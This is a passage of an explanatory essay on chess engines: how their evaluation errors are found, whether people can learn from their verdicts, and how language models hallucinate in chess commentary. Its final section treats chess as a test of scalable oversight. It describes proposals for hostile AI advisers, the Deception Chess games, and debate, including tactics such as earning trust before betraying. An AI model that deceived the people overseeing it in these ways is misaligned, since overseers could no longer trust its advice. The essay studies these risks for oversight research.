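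Engines had already misled some of the voters earlier in the ending. In *The Kasparov-World Queen Endgame*, Krush, Regan and Hodges report that several well-known programs rated 52...Kb2, which narrowly won the vote, slightly above the alternatives. They later concluded that it loses to 53.Qh2+ Ka1 54.Qf2, whereas 52...Kc1 would have held. Kasparov missed the win and played 54.Qf4. This verdict is less secure than Karrer's because Black still had two pawns, which left seven pieces on the board, and Krush and her colleagues had to analyse by hand until a capture led to a position in the tables. During the game they had thought 53.Qe4 was harmless, but in January 2000 they found what looked like a quick win for White after it.

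### Why engines go wrong

Players call the limit of an engine's search its horizon. If the refutation of a move lies just past the horizon, the score can be badly wrong until the engine searches deeper.

Some wins are so long that a deeper search hardly helps. In one sideline of the Kasparov game, Black plays the king to b2 a move earlier and loses a pawn with check. The tables show that White then wins, but mate can take another 89 moves. An engine without a table has to choose positions that it scores a little higher, but in such endings the score may barely change for dozens of moves. Engines missed the winning pawn exchange in Tiviakov–Korsunsky for this reason.

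Fortresses cause the opposite error, because the engine counts extra pieces that the stronger side can never use. *Diversifying AI* tested AlphaZero on 53 such positions, which people composed or collected to confuse engines. In the best-known one, named after the physicist Roger Penrose, White draws by keeping the king on light squares. People can solve most of them, but a version of AlphaZero with less training solved 3.6%, even with a million simulations per position.

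The researchers then let AlphaZero start some of its training games from the puzzle positions, without showing it the solutions, and it solved 96% of the puzzles. The positions had been difficult because nothing like them came up when AlphaZero played itself from the normal starting position.

Training on the puzzles helped AlphaZero only with similar positions. When the researchers trained it on a random part of the set, it solved 88% of the rest. When they trained it on one Penrose position and tested it on another, it solved 12%. These results show that an evaluator can be far stronger than any human and still fail on almost a whole class of positions that people understand. The percentages don't measure how often AlphaZero would go wrong in a normal game, since the puzzles were chosen for their difficulty.

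### Testing engines against exact tables

For endings with few pieces, researchers can compare an engine's moves with the correct ones. *Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero?* did this for 17 endings with three to five pieces. It used every position with three or four pieces and a 1% sample of those with five, about 18 million in all. A move counted as a mistake if it worsened the result.

| Ending | True value | Stockfish 15.1 mistakes | Leela mistakes |
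|---|---|---|---|
| Queen against bare king | Win | 0.1% | 1.0% |
| Queen and rook against pawn | Win | 0.3% | 1.1% |
| Rook against pawn | Win | 3.6% | 1.2% |
| Queen against rook | Draw | 9.6% | 4.6% |
| Bishop and knight against pawn | Draw | 7.5% | 3.6% |
| All endings | Win | 1.5% | 1.3% |
| All endings | Draw | 1.7% | 1.1% |

Sadmine and her colleagues measured these error rates with both engines choosing moves from their networks' estimates alone, without searching ahead, and set to a rating of 2850, far below their full strength. The rates therefore don't show how often the engines err in normal use. When the researchers allowed a search of up to 400 positions in four of the endings, both engines made far fewer mistakes. But every search still ends in these estimates, so errors in them can affect the result when the search can't reach a decisive position.

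Some of the mistakes would surprise a beginner. Stockfish rarely went wrong with a queen and rook against a pawn, but in 87% of the cases where it did, White was attacking the pawn, which a human player would usually take.

The tables need checking too, as the errors in the first six-piece one showed. Hurd and Haworth's *Data Assurance in Opaque Computations* surveys errors made in building such tables. One safeguard is to build a table twice with separate programs. Two independent sets of tables for up to five pieces agreed on the number of mutual zugzwangs, positions in which having to move is a disadvantage for either player. But two programmers can still misunderstand the same rule. Hurd went further in *Formal Verification of Chess Endgame Databases*, deriving tables by formal proof from a precise statement of the rules. He proved, for example, that the longest win with a rook against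 a bishop is mate in 29.

### Looking for contradictions

Most positions have too many pieces for a table. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, proposed a test that doesn't require the right answer. It starts from positions whose true values must be related in a known way, and checks whether the engine's evaluations are related in the same way. If f(x) is the evaluation of position x, the rule is

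P(x₁, x₂, …) ⇒ Q(f(x₁), f(x₂), …).

P is a relation between positions that a person can verify, such as "the second position is the first with the colours swapped". Q is the relation that must then hold between the engine's evaluations of those positions, such as "they are equal from the point of view of the player to move". If P is true and Q is false, at least one of the evaluations is wrong.

Fluri and his colleagues used four checks on Leela:

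- **Forced move.** If a player has only one legal move, the evaluation should be the same before and after it.
- **Recommended move.** The evaluation should also stay about the same after the move that Leela considers best.
- **Board transformation.** Without pawns or castling, the board has no fixed direction, so rotating or reflecting it should change nothing.
- **Position mirroring.** If White and Black exchange set-ups and it becomes the other player's turn, the player to move should have the same chances as before.

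To evaluate each position, Leela searched 400 positions and gave a score from −1 (a loss) to +1 (a win). The check on board transformations used 200,000 generated positions without pawns and measured the largest difference in score between each original and its seven transformed versions. Each of the other checks used 400,000 positions from a database of games.

| Check | Difference above 0.05 | Above 0.25 | Above 0.5 | Above 0.75 |
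|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board transformation | 20.2% | 0.6% | 0.09% | 0.02% |
| Recommended move | 19.5% | 0.2% | 0.03% | 0.01% |
| Forced move | 6.3% | 0.05% | 0.01% | under 0.01% |
| Position mirroring | 0.4% | 0.01% | under 0.01% | 0% |

Scores are estimates, so a small difference, such as 0.30 becoming 0.36 after a reflection, matters little. A difference of 0.5 is serious because it amounts to a quarter of a point in the expected result. About 180 of the 200,000 transformed positions and 120 of the 400,000 recommended moves had differences that large. The transformation check was also the most demanding, because comparing the scores of eight versions of a position gives more chances to find a difference than comparing two.

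One of the large failures came from a master game. Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended moving a rook to e8. After that move, it put Black's chances at 0%, because White could now force mate.

More search reduced the number of failures, but slowly. When Fluri and his colleagues increased the search eightfold, to 3,200 positions, the number fell by a factor of 3 to 6.6, depending on the check and the size of the difference. Failures fell roughly as a power of the amount of search. If that trend continued, reducing them a hundredfold would take 160 to 6,000 times as much search.

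Researchers also searched for failures deliberately, using a genetic algorithm that kept the positions where Leela's evaluations were most inconsistent, altered them slightly and tested the new ones. With Leela searching 1,600 positions, random sampling found differences above 0.75 in 0.01% of positions, while the genetic algorithm found them in 0.09% on its first run. A low failure rate on random positions therefore doesn't mean failures will stay rare when an opponent can choose the positions. Stockfish also failed some cases of every check, although its scores aren't directly comparable with Leela's.

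As with Winter's coherence test for annotators, a contradiction shows that at least one evaluation is wrong, but not which one. An engine can pass these checks and still be wrong, for example by giving White a winning score in a drawn fortress and the same score when the board is rotated or mirrored.

The method also worked on language models. Fluri and his colleagues gave GPT-4 pairs of future events and asked for the probability of each, alone and given the other. In 59% of cases the answers clearly violated Bayes' rule, which relates these probabilities. Fixing one kind of inconsistency also need not fix another. Prompting GPT-4 to consider a question together with its opposite reduced clear contradictions between the two from 10.9% to 2.9%, but contradictions between different wordings of the same question rose from 12.5% to 17.3%.

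### Are the contradictions bugs?

Méndez and colleagues published similar tests of Stockfish, which software engineers call metamorphic tests, in 2023 and reported many failures. Martin, Khelladi and colleagues repeated that work in 2025 in *Re-evaluating Metamorphic Testing of Chess Engines*. They got the same results under the same conditions, but they thought the conditions were unfair. The positions included random arrangements and mate problems, and Stockfish had searched to a depth of only 10 plies. Four titled players they interviewed all said this was too shallow to be useful, and one called 30 plies the minimum for serious preparation.

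At that depth, about 10% of the original positions failed the colour-swapping check even with the loosest tolerance. In these cases the two scores differed by more than a pawn, and either one was over three times the other or they favoured different sides. Martin and his colleagues then searched 21,000 positions from Lichess games to depth 20. Failures were rare, and almost disappeared when they ignored differences of up to about 0.30 pawns. Deeper search alone doesn't explain the drop, because colour-swapping failures became more common at greater depth on the original mix of positions.

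The researchers traced many of the differences to the order in which Stockfish lists the legal moves. Reflecting the board changes that order, and because finding a good move early lets the engine skip others, it then searches different lines. When they altered the program to use the same order for a position and its mirror image, more than 95% of the differences in random positions disappeared at depth 10. At depth 20, the change removed only about 10% of the differences entirely, although it made roughly half negligible.

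Martin and his colleagues conclude that this is a feature of how engines search, not a bug. That is a reasonable answer for a programmer deciding whether to change the code, because forcing the same order would slow Stockfish down without making it stronger, but it is less helpful to someone who relies on the score. In one position from a game by Magnus Carlsen, Stockfish 15 gave White an advantage of 0.66 at depth 20. With the colours swapped, it gave the same side an advantage of 2.17, so at least one score was badly off even though the program was working as intended.

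The disagreement over that position disappeared after depth 25. In a sample of 200 realistic positions, Martin and his colleagues found that every contradiction disappeared within 15 minutes of search. But 200 positions are too few to rule out the rare failures that Fluri and his colleagues were looking for. If one position in a thousand had a lasting contradiction, a sample of 200 would contain none 82% of the time.

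A consistency check also depends on the compared positions being equivalent. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), a study of how language models evaluate chess positions, reflects the board from left to right. The reflected position is equivalent only if neither side can still castle, because reflection puts the kings on the wrong squares for castling. Reflection removed castling rights in 349 of the 500 pairs tested, so the positions in those pairs weren't exactly equivalent. The researchers kept only pairs that Stockfish scored about equally. This filter works for testing language models, which are much weaker at chess than Stockfish, but it couldn't be used to test the strongest evaluator available.

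### More search, other engines and play-outs

Errors have come to light in five main ways, each with its own blind spot:

| Method | What it can show | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Exact table | The true value of the position | Anything with too many pieces; errors in the table itself |
| More search | That an earlier score was premature | Fortresses and wins still beyond the horizon |
| A second engine of different design | That at least one engine is wrong when they disagree | Errors that both engines share |
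| Play-outs between engines | Whether an advantage can be converted in practice | A defence or a plan that neither engine finds |
| Consistency check | That at least one score is wrong | Errors that are the same in every version |

Longer search is the easiest check to apply, and it was enough to correct Speelman's ending. It is hard to know when to stop, though, because a score that has been steady for an hour may still change. Play-outs, in which two strong engines play on from the position, help when the score is high but nobody can see how to make progress. If the engines keep drawing from a supposed win, the position may be a fortress.

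A second engine is most useful if it makes different mistakes from the first. *Diversifying AI* trained a team of ten AlphaZero players that shared one network, and rewarded nine of them for reaching positions that the others didn't. On five sets of difficult puzzles, the team solved more than AlphaZero did alone. More varied teams also did better than more uniform ones.

The team is useful only if there is a way to pick the right answer when its members disagree. The researchers tested simple rules for this, such as trusting the player that gave its own move the highest evaluation. No such rule can solve a puzzle that every member gets wrong, and a poor rule can discard a correct solution. With a good rule, the team was 50 Elo points stronger than AlphaZero in games.

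Agreement between Stockfish and Leela is weaker evidence that an evaluation is right than agreement between unrelated engines would be. The two search in different ways, but Stockfish's current network was trained on Leela's scores, so it may have picked up some of Leela's errors.

### Correct scores that mislead people

Even a correct evaluation can be a poor guide to games between humans. Park (2026), in *Engine-Equal, Human-Unequal*, tested this with 1,661 opening positions that were common in Lichess games in October 2025 and that Stockfish 18 scored within 0.10 pawns of zero at depth 28. Players had reached these positions about 16 million times. Leela agreed with Stockfish about all but one of them.

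Park calculated how far the results from each position differed from what the players' ratings predicted:

skew = average of (White's actual result − White's expected result).

The expected result also allowed for the speed of the game and White's usual small advantage. The skew was typically about two percentage points, favouring White in some positions and Black in others.

Differences this small could easily be chance, so Park divided the accounts into two random groups and kept only games between players in the same group. He then tested whether a position's skew in one group predicted its skew in the other. To avoid just measuring which openings suit White, he compared each position only with others from the same opening. The slope was 0.69, so if White did five points better than the opening's average in one group, the best prediction for the other group was about three and a half points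 better. None of 1,000 random reshufflings within openings produced a slope that large.

The pattern was much the same in games from June 2026, with a slope of 0.90 because Park had more games for each position. He also found it when he measured players below 1500 and players above 1800 separately. In 71 positions the skew was at least five points in the same direction in both groups, and in four of those it was at least ten.

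The players' thinking times fit the same pattern. In the 71 positions with large skews, the side that did worse than expected spent about 4.2 seconds on its next move, adjusted for the speed of the game, while the other side spent 2.5. In similar positions with little skew, players spent 3.2 seconds. One player may therefore face harder decisions even when the engine scores the position as zero.

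None of the methods for finding errors would flag these positions, because the scores are probably correct. A tiny remaining advantage, within 0.10 pawns, explains only about 2% of the variation in skew between positions from the same opening. But for someone choosing an opening, a reliable difference of five points matters more than whether the engine shows 0.00 or 0.08.

People choose their openings, and those who enter a particular line with White may know it better than opponents who reach it by accident. Park therefore doesn't claim that the positions themselves cause the skew, and he plans a second study that assigns positions to players at random and has them play both sides.

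## Can people understand a verdict they could not have reached?

A player can know that a verdict is correct and still be unable to use it. In 1977 Ken Thompson's table for queen against rook was on show at a computer conference in Toronto. The side with the queen wins from nearly every starting position, and masters could normally do it against any human opponent. Two international masters, Hans Berliner and Lawrence Day, repeatedly failed to win against the table's defence. They wanted to know the ideas behind it, but Thompson couldn't tell them because the table contained about four million positions but no explanations. The story comes from the computer scientist Donald Michie, whom van Emden and Vellino quote in *From Chinese Room to Human Window*.

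Berliner and Day could have looked up any verdict in the table, and they could have played through a winning line move by move. But they couldn't find the win themselves against a defence that no human had ever shown them. These abilities need different tests:

| Ability | How to test it |
|---|---|
| Confirming a verdict | Look up the position in a table, or repeat the search |
| Following a demonstration | Play through the line and explain why the alternatives fail |
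| Judging a new position | Assess or play an unfamiliar position without the machine's help |

### The human window

Michie asked what form a program's knowledge must take for people to use it. He thought they must be able to understand why the method works and also to carry it out. Anyone can look up a move in a table, but the entry gives no reason for the move. A full search is easy to understand, because it needs only the rules of chess and the principle that what is good for one player is bad for the other, but nobody can follow all the lines.

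Some methods fall between these extremes. A program can use rules that each give one move for a whole class of positions, or it can divide the ending into stages, such as driving the enemy king to the edge of the board, and search only to the end of the current stage. Michie called the range of methods that people can both understand and carry out the "human window". He considered it an open question, for each task, whether such a window exists.

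He was concerned about supervision. In the 1970s the steel company Hoogovens put a computer in charge of a rolling mill and kept the human operators on to override it if something went wrong. The operators couldn't make sense of what the mill was doing under computer control. At first they were tempted to step in when the computer was working well, and after they learned to stand back, they failed to step in when needed.

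Writing the knowledge as rules doesn't guarantee that people will understand it. Michie (1985) gives an example in *Current Developments in Artificial Intelligence and Expert Systems*. The computer scientist Ross Quinlan studied whether, in rook against knight, the side with the rook could capture the knight or give mate within three plies. Masters sometimes needed half a minute to decide and occasionally got it wrong. Quinlan chose 49 features of a position, and a learning program used 715 examples to build a decision tree, a branching series of simple tests that ends in an answer. The tree had 177 nodes and ran five times as fast as the best search program Quinlan could write. But a chess master found it "completely opaque". He could have worked through the tests for any position without learning why they gave the right answer.

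Barry Jacobsen, an expert on soybean diseases, did adopt a machine's rules. He had helped write rules that diagnosed 83% of new cases correctly, and later improved them to 93%. Rules that a program derived from examples were right in more than 99% of cases, and Jacobsen began using them for reference in place of his own. Michie thought machine-made rules could stay intelligible in harder fields if programmers divided each problem into smaller ones.

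### Roycroft and the two bishops

Michie's group also wanted to know whether a person could master an ending that nobody had understood before. They chose two bishops against knight, where Thompson's table had overturned the old verdict. Michie and Hayes-Michie (1988) describe the work in *Semi-Automatic Methods of Knowledge Enhancement*, a report for the US Army, which funded it.

John Roycroft, whom the researchers call the world's foremost endgame scholar, studied the ending in long sessions with the table. He divided the longest win into five phases and published detailed descriptions of the winning method in *EG*. The researchers then tested him and concluded that he couldn't master the entire ending but had achieved "at least partial mastery".

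Roycroft could therefore do more than follow the computer's line. He could describe its stages and handle some of the positions himself. But their summary gives no score, and he was only one person, with far more knowledge and patience than most players.

Because he had done this well, the group moved on to a harder ending, queen against two bishops. They sent thirteen grandmasters a 71-move winning line and asked them to describe its main features, such as phases of play, and any patterns they noticed. They enclosed Roycroft's five phases for the earlier ending as a guide. Only three grandmasters replied, and all three asked the researchers not to make their comments public.

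Michie and Hayes-Michie thought the complexity of the ending had awed the grandmasters. That may be true, but a request that arrives by post is also easy to ignore. The task was also hard because a single line shows the best moves but not what happens after other moves, which a player needs to see to understand why the best moves are best.

The group also tried to get a computer to invent the concepts. They gave a program called CIGOL two positions that are illegal because the kings are next to each other. White's rook was on h1 in both. White's king was on c4 and Black's on d5 in the first position, and they were on c5 and d6 in the second. CIGOL first proposed that any position with the rook on h1 and the kings on the c- and d-columns was illegal, but the user rejected this. It then proposed a new relation that linked 4 with 5 and 5 with 6, which the user named "adjacent".

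This procedure kept the program's concepts understandable, because a person had to approve and name each one. But the researchers had deliberately started with an easy problem, and every beginner knows that kings can't stand next to each other. They were still far from explaining the endgame of queen against two bishops.

### Nunn's books

John Nunn did more to make the tables useful to ordinary players. In the 1990s he drew on Thompson's tables to write three books, on rook endings, pawnless endings, and endings with bishops and knights. A second trilogy, published in 2009 and 2010, covered core knowledge, rook endings and other endings. Haworth, who announced it in a computer-games journal, reports that Nunn chose positions that illustrated useful concepts and principles, and supported his analysis with strong engines and the full set of six-piece tables.

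Michie had hoped for methods that were complete, correct and understandable, but Nunn gave up completeness. A principle that fits in a sentence will have exceptions, but a player can remember it at the board, and the tables ensure that the book's examples are sound. Choosing those examples took a very strong player who could recognise which of the tables' millions of positions were instructive. Haworth found the writing accessible even to casual readers, but he reports no test of how well they played afterwards.

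### Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero knew

Nunn looked for ideas in the tables himself. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*, first posted in 2023 and later published in the journal *PNAS*, describes an attempt to extract ideas directly from AlphaZero and teach them to grandmasters. The researchers wanted ideas that people didn't already have, so they couldn't begin with a list of human concepts, as McGrath and colleagues had done. Their method had four steps:

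1. **Choose the positions.** They took two versions of AlphaZero that were 75 Elo points apart and kept positions where the two preferred different moves. The reason for the better move was then probably something AlphaZero had learned late in training.
2. **Find a concept.** In each position, AlphaZero's search produces a line it prefers and others it rejects. The researchers looked for a weighted sum of the numbers inside the network that was at least as high at every step of the preferred line as at the same step of the rejected ones. They also allowed the reverse, for cases where AlphaZero was avoiding something.
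3. **Check that it can be taught.** They took an early version of AlphaZero that chose the final version's move in fewer than 20% of the positions illustrating the concept. They trained it on some of these positions and tested it on the rest. This step removed 97.6% of the concepts.
4. **Check that it is new.** They compared 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games with as many from human games, and kept a concept only if patterns from AlphaZero's games reproduced it better. This removed another 27.1% of what was left.

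In symbols, the second step looks for weights v such that

v · z(preferred line, step t) ≥ v · z(rejected line, step t) for every t,

where z is the list of numbers by which one layer of the network represents the position. Many sets of weights may satisfy this, so the researchers chose one that keeps the total size of the weights as small as possible, which sets most of them to zero.

The researchers first tried the method on concepts that people had already labelled. The inequality held in about 92% of new comparisons for strategic themes from a standard set of test positions, but in only 76% for concepts taken from Stockfish. The researchers also changed the network's numbers slightly in the direction of a strategic theme, and AlphaZero then solved more puzzles on that theme. This is better evidence that the network uses a concept than a successful prediction alone.

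Fewer than 2% of the candidate concepts passed both checks. But the last check can't establish that an idea is new to human players, because they may know it and rarely get the chance to use it, or know it and wrongly reject it.

Four grandmasters took part, one rated between 2600 and 2700 and the others between 2700 and 2800. Each first solved four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They then saw the same puzzles again with AlphaZero's move and main lines. Finally, they solved new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. The numbers of puzzles below follow from this design and the published percentages:

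| Grandmaster | Before seeing AlphaZero's lines | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 16 (44%) |

One concept involved improving your own pieces while restricting the opponent's. In one of its puzzles, the grandmaster developed White's bishop to e3 at once. AlphaZero chose 9.Bg5, which provokes Black into pushing a pawn to h6, and retreated the bishop to e3 only after that. The pawn on h6 leaves Black's king more vulnerable. In one line, White later gives up the queen for a knight and a bishop and continues developing, which works only because the pawn is on h6.

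After seeing the line, the grandmaster called 9.Bg5 clever and explained why. He had not found AlphaZero's plan in any of the first four puzzles on this concept, but he then found it in two of four new ones. In one of them, White moves a bishop to b3 to tie a black rook to the defence of a pawn before starting play on the other side of the board. This position looks nothing like the one with 9.Bg5, so he had learned more than a particular move.

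Another concept, playing for space while behind in material, was less successful. In the first test, a grandmaster found AlphaZero's pawn move to g4 but missed the queen move to g2 that was part of the plan. In the last test, he rejected 18.a4 because Black's rook could go to c5 and keep the extra material. AlphaZero's line continues with the pawn to a5 and a6, and the rook ends up badly placed.

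All four grandmasters improved, but the numbers are small. Their combined score rose from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24, and one of them solved only one more puzzle. If each player had been as likely to get worse as better, all four would have improved about one time in sixteen. The second set of puzzles may also have been easier than the first. The researchers acknowledge that the difficulty varied, and they had no comparison group that solved both sets without seeing AlphaZero's lines.

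The scores can understate or overstate how much the players understood. Grandmasters often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments but chose another, which counted as wrong. But a player who has just seen a dozen surprising moves may start looking for more, and could score better without understanding the concept. The study is still the most direct evidence that top players can learn from a stronger evaluator and apply the lesson to new positions. It doesn't show how long the improvement lasted or whether it helped them win games.

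### Lines that few people could play

Most players get nothing like this training. They see a score and the engine's main line, the sequence of best moves for both sides. Barthelemy (2025), in *Chess variation entropy and engine relevance for humans*, estimated how hard such lines are to find. For each ply he took the gap Δ between the scores of the best and second-best moves, and assumed that a player finds the best one with probability

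p = 1 / (1 + exp(−Δ/Δ₀)).

The number Δ₀ represents skill. A player with a small Δ₀ can tell apart moves of nearly equal value. Barthelemy set it at 1.00 pawn for beginners, 0.50 for intermediate players and 0.10 for experts. The entropy of a line of eight plies is then

S = −(log₂ p₁ + log₂ p₂ + … + log₂ p₈).

It runs from 0, if every move is obvious, to 8, if every move is a coin toss. Suppose the best move is half a pawn better than the alternative at every ply:

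| Player | Chance of finding each move | Entropy | Chance of finding all eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner | 62% | 5.5 | 2% |
| Intermediate | 73% | 3.6 | 8% |
| Expert | 99% | 0.1 | 95% |

Barthelemy treated an entropy of 4 as the limit of what people can comfortably handle, since it corresponds to 16 equally likely outcomes. He applied the formula to about 9,500 positions from 100 games at the 2023 World Rapid Championship, using Stockfish's scores. For beginners, the average entropy stayed between 6 and 7 throughout the game. For experts, it began near 4 and soon fell, then rose again in long endgames.

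Experts had the most trouble in nearly equal positions. About 64% of all positions scored within one pawn of zero. Beginners and intermediate players faced high entropy across a much wider range of scores, even when one side was four pawns ahead. Barthelemy concludes that engine scores often have limited practical value for human players, and that programs should adapt their advice to the user's skill.

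The conclusion is plausible, but it comes from a model, and Barthelemy didn't test it by asking beginners to find the moves. The entropy also measures how hard it is to reproduce the engine's exact line, which can be much harder than keeping the advantage. If two moves are equally good, the formula treats the choice as a coin toss and adds one bit, although the player loses nothing by choosing either. Some of the high entropy in nearly equal positions therefore comes from positions with several good moves, which may be easy to play.

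### Putting the reasons into words

An engine's line shows the moves but not their purpose. Language models can write explanations in the style of a human annotator, but a fluent explanation may be false. *Hallucinations on the Board* (Hebbar, Oh and colleagues, 2026) checks such commentary one claim at a time.

Six models were asked to explain a move to an intermediate player. Of the 325 test cases, 75 came from a textbook and 50 from annotated modern tournament games. The other 200 used 100 positions twice each, once with the engine's best move and once with a mistake a person would be likely to make. Four of the models wrote commentary both with and without access to Stockfish and other chess tools.

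The checking program split each commentary into small claims. In one example, a model wrote that moving the queen to e4 centralised it, attacked a bishop on b4 and prepared its entry along the e-file. The queen reached the centre, but it didn't attack b4, and a pawn blocked the e-file. A language model, GPT-5.4, judged each claim using more than 15 tools that could look up pieces, list attacks, play out moves or consult Stockfish. Without such tools, a language-model judge had given 4.9 out of 5 to a commentary in which two of the three main claims contained errors.

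When the models wrote without tools, the share of their checkable claims that were false ranged from 10.0% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 55.5% for Qwen3-8B, a small open model. Tools reduced GPT-5.4's rate from 22.0% to 9.2%, and made the models much better at distinguishing good moves from mistakes.

The researchers also measured how many of the ideas identified by human experts appeared in the commentary on the 125 textbook and tournament positions:

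| Model | Expert ideas covered without tools | With tools |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 44.6% | 44.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 45.3% | 58.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 30.1% | 53.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 58.2% | 48.2% |

Gemini did worse with tools because in 25 positions it used up its allowance of tool calls and wrote nothing. GPT-5.4 made fewer than half as many false claims with them but covered no more of the experts' ideas. A tool can check whether a queen attacks a bishop, but the model still has to judge whether the attack matters.

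These coverage figures may understate the quality of the commentaries, since a commentary got no credit for a sound idea that the human annotators hadn't mentioned. The companies have also released stronger models since the test, so current error rates may be lower. Hebbar and colleagues found that their program's judgments agreed with those of human experts about as well as the experts agreed with each other.

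Checking the claims doesn't show whether a reader learns anything. A commentary can be true in every detail and still miss the point of the move, or leave out the one fact that would change the reader's mind. These failures matter most if the adviser may want to deceive. Hebbar and colleagues tested the explanations but did not test readers. To find out whether an explanation taught someone to judge positions, researchers would have to test the reader on new positions afterwards, as they did with the four grandmasters.

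## Can a weaker player tell good advice from bad?

The four grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's lines could assume that nobody was trying to mislead them, but people who supervise a powerful AI system may not be able to assume this. Researchers use the term "scalable oversight" for methods that let a weaker judge, either a person or a less capable program, supervise a stronger system.

These methods are hard to test because when the system knows more than the judge, often nobody can say whether the judge decided correctly. Chess makes testing easier because the adviser can be far stronger than the player, and anyone can still see who won. A tablebase or a stronger engine can also check each piece of advice afterwards.

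### An adviser who may want you to lose

*Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety* (Miller, Yampolskiy and colleagues, 2021) proposes training chess programs as advisers that might be hostile. Before the game, a random draw gives the player either a friendly adviser or one trained to make the player lose. The player knows the odds but not the result of the draw. Before each move, the adviser can suggest one or more moves, with or without reasons.

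The odds have to be bad enough that a player who always obeyed would do worse than one who never listened. Suppose that obeying a friendly adviser raises the chance of winning by 30 percentage points, while obeying a hostile one lowers it by 45. If p is the chance that the adviser is friendly, obeying pays only when

30 × p > 45 × (1 − p), which means p > 60%.

A player who can recognise and reject enough bad advice to cut the loss from 45 points to 15 should listen whenever p, the chance that the adviser is friendly, is above 33%. The value of p below which a player stops listening therefore measures how well that player can judge advice, which is why Miller and colleagues wanted to find it. They would be more worried if players ignored every adviser with p below 40% than if they ignored only those with p below 20%.

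The test doesn't work in nearly lost positions. A player with a 2% chance of winning should follow advice from almost anyone, so the researchers can't learn anything about the player's judgment from seeing the advice followed. They would record the player's own estimate of the chances to account for this. To see whether the advice made a difference, they could also have the player choose a move first, and then allow only that move or one the adviser suggested.

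A hostile adviser has to steer the game toward positions where a bad move looks good and the opponent can punish it a few moves later, because the player would stop listening if it recommended obvious blunders. This requires knowing how people judge positions as well as how to play. Giving good advice to win the player's trust is also risky, since the player may reach a position they can win without further help.

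Even a friendly adviser may have to recommend moves that look strong to the player as well as being strong, because the best move may look strange and a hostile adviser can say anything that a friendly one can.

Miller and colleagues reported no experiments. They wanted to start with programs in all the roles, because training takes millions of games, and have people take over as players later. *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (2026), a review of chess research, says that reliance on advice is an established topic in studies of human players but that comparable questions about chess programs are less developed.

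### Deception Chess

In 2023, members of the online forum LessWrong tried a similar test with human advisers. *Deception Chess* (Zane, 2023) describes the first game. Alex, who was at roughly 800 to 900 on the US Chess Federation's rating scale, played White against Komodo 12, a chess program set to a level that Zane put at 1200 to 1300. Three advisers at about 1500 to 1600 discussed each move with him in a chat room. Zane advised him honestly, while the other two, Adam Yedidia and a user called aphyer, tried to make him lose.

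A player rated 400 points below the opponent can expect to score about 9% of the points, but Alex won. The dishonest advisers had begun by recommending good moves. White's first big mistake was pushing a pawn to d6 on move 17, which Adam suggested and nobody strongly opposed. Adam later kept advising White to move the king to h1, which everyone else considered bad. He felt unable to drop the idea because an honest adviser would have known that the two people disagreeing with him were dishonest, and their disagreement alone wouldn't have changed his mind.

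The other dishonest adviser, aphyer, planned to give almost entirely honest advice until late in the game and then betray Alex. This hid him so well that after Adam had given himself away, Alex was 70% sure aphyer was the honest one. But Komodo played so badly that the game was decided before aphyer could do real damage.

One of his lies even helped Alex. On move 21, he privately agreed with the others that White should play the queen to d5, but to mislead Alex, he warned that the queen might get trapped there and suggested that the move was a plot to help Black. Alex played the queen to d3 instead. An engine later showed that the queen really could have been trapped on d5. On move 30, Alex rejected an honest recommendation to push a pawn to f7 because it involved a sacrifice and looked suspicious, but he won anyway.

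Alex's win doesn't show that he could tell who was honest, just as the result of a chess game doesn't show which moves were good. His own account suggests that he won because he concentrated on judging the moves, and he made little effort to test the advisers. He treated agreement among all three as a strong signal and avoided positions that looked risky, no matter who recommended them. He found it much easier to compare the suggested moves than to find good ones himself.

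In the second game, the player identified both dishonest advisers but lost. Max, who was new to chess, had Black against a weaker version of Komodo, with advisers rated about 1900 on Chess.com. After the game he was sure that one of the advisers had been lying, and when he learned that there had been two liars, he named the other with 90% confidence. But on move 22, worried about running out of time, he had followed a dishonest suggestion to take a rook in the corner with his knight. The honest adviser had called this a horrible blunder, and White replied by capturing Max's queen. Max may have become sure about the first liar only after he lost the queen.

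The gap in skill also meant that the advisers could hardly discuss lines of more than one or two moves with Max. They argued about general strategy instead, where the honest adviser found it harder to justify his suggestions.

Two games are too few to show how often such advice works. If the games were independent and had the same chance of success, one win and one loss would be compatible with a success rate anywhere from about 1% to 99%. Nobody had Alex or Max play the same programs without advisers, so the effect of the advice is unknown. The dishonest advisers were amateurs, and aphyer thought he had played his role too badly to show much about what a superhuman AI could do.

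Readers disagreed about whether Max's confusion over chess notation and his shortage of time had spoiled the second game. Some argued that people supervising AI will also be confused and short of time, so a good test should include these problems. Another suggestion was to test single moves, because in a whole game the player can learn whom to trust by seeing how earlier advice turned out. Zane planned to run more games but ran only these two.

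### Debate between two advisers

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed a more structured method called debate, in which two AI systems argue for different answers and a weaker judge decides which is right. In chess, one adviser might claim that a move wins, and the other would have to show the reply that refutes it.

Alekhine's note about the supposed perpetual check against Spielmann shows how this could work. Suppose the first adviser repeats Alekhine's claim that White draws with 30.Rxg7, and the second replies 30...Rf1+. The first must then move White's king to h2 or g2. If he chooses g2, the second plays 31...Nf4+. If the first then takes the rook, 32...e2+ follows and the pawn promotes. The judge doesn't have to examine 31.Kh2, because the first adviser would have chosen it if it were a better defence.

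The debate greatly reduces the number of lines the judge has to check. If both sides have three reasonable moves at every turn, there are 3⁸ = 6,561 possible lines of eight plies (four moves by each side). A full refutation needs only one reply to each of the first adviser's moves, which still leaves 3⁴ = 81 lines, whereas the judge in the debate follows only one. But this works only if both advisers can find their best moves and the judge can recognise the result at the end of the line.

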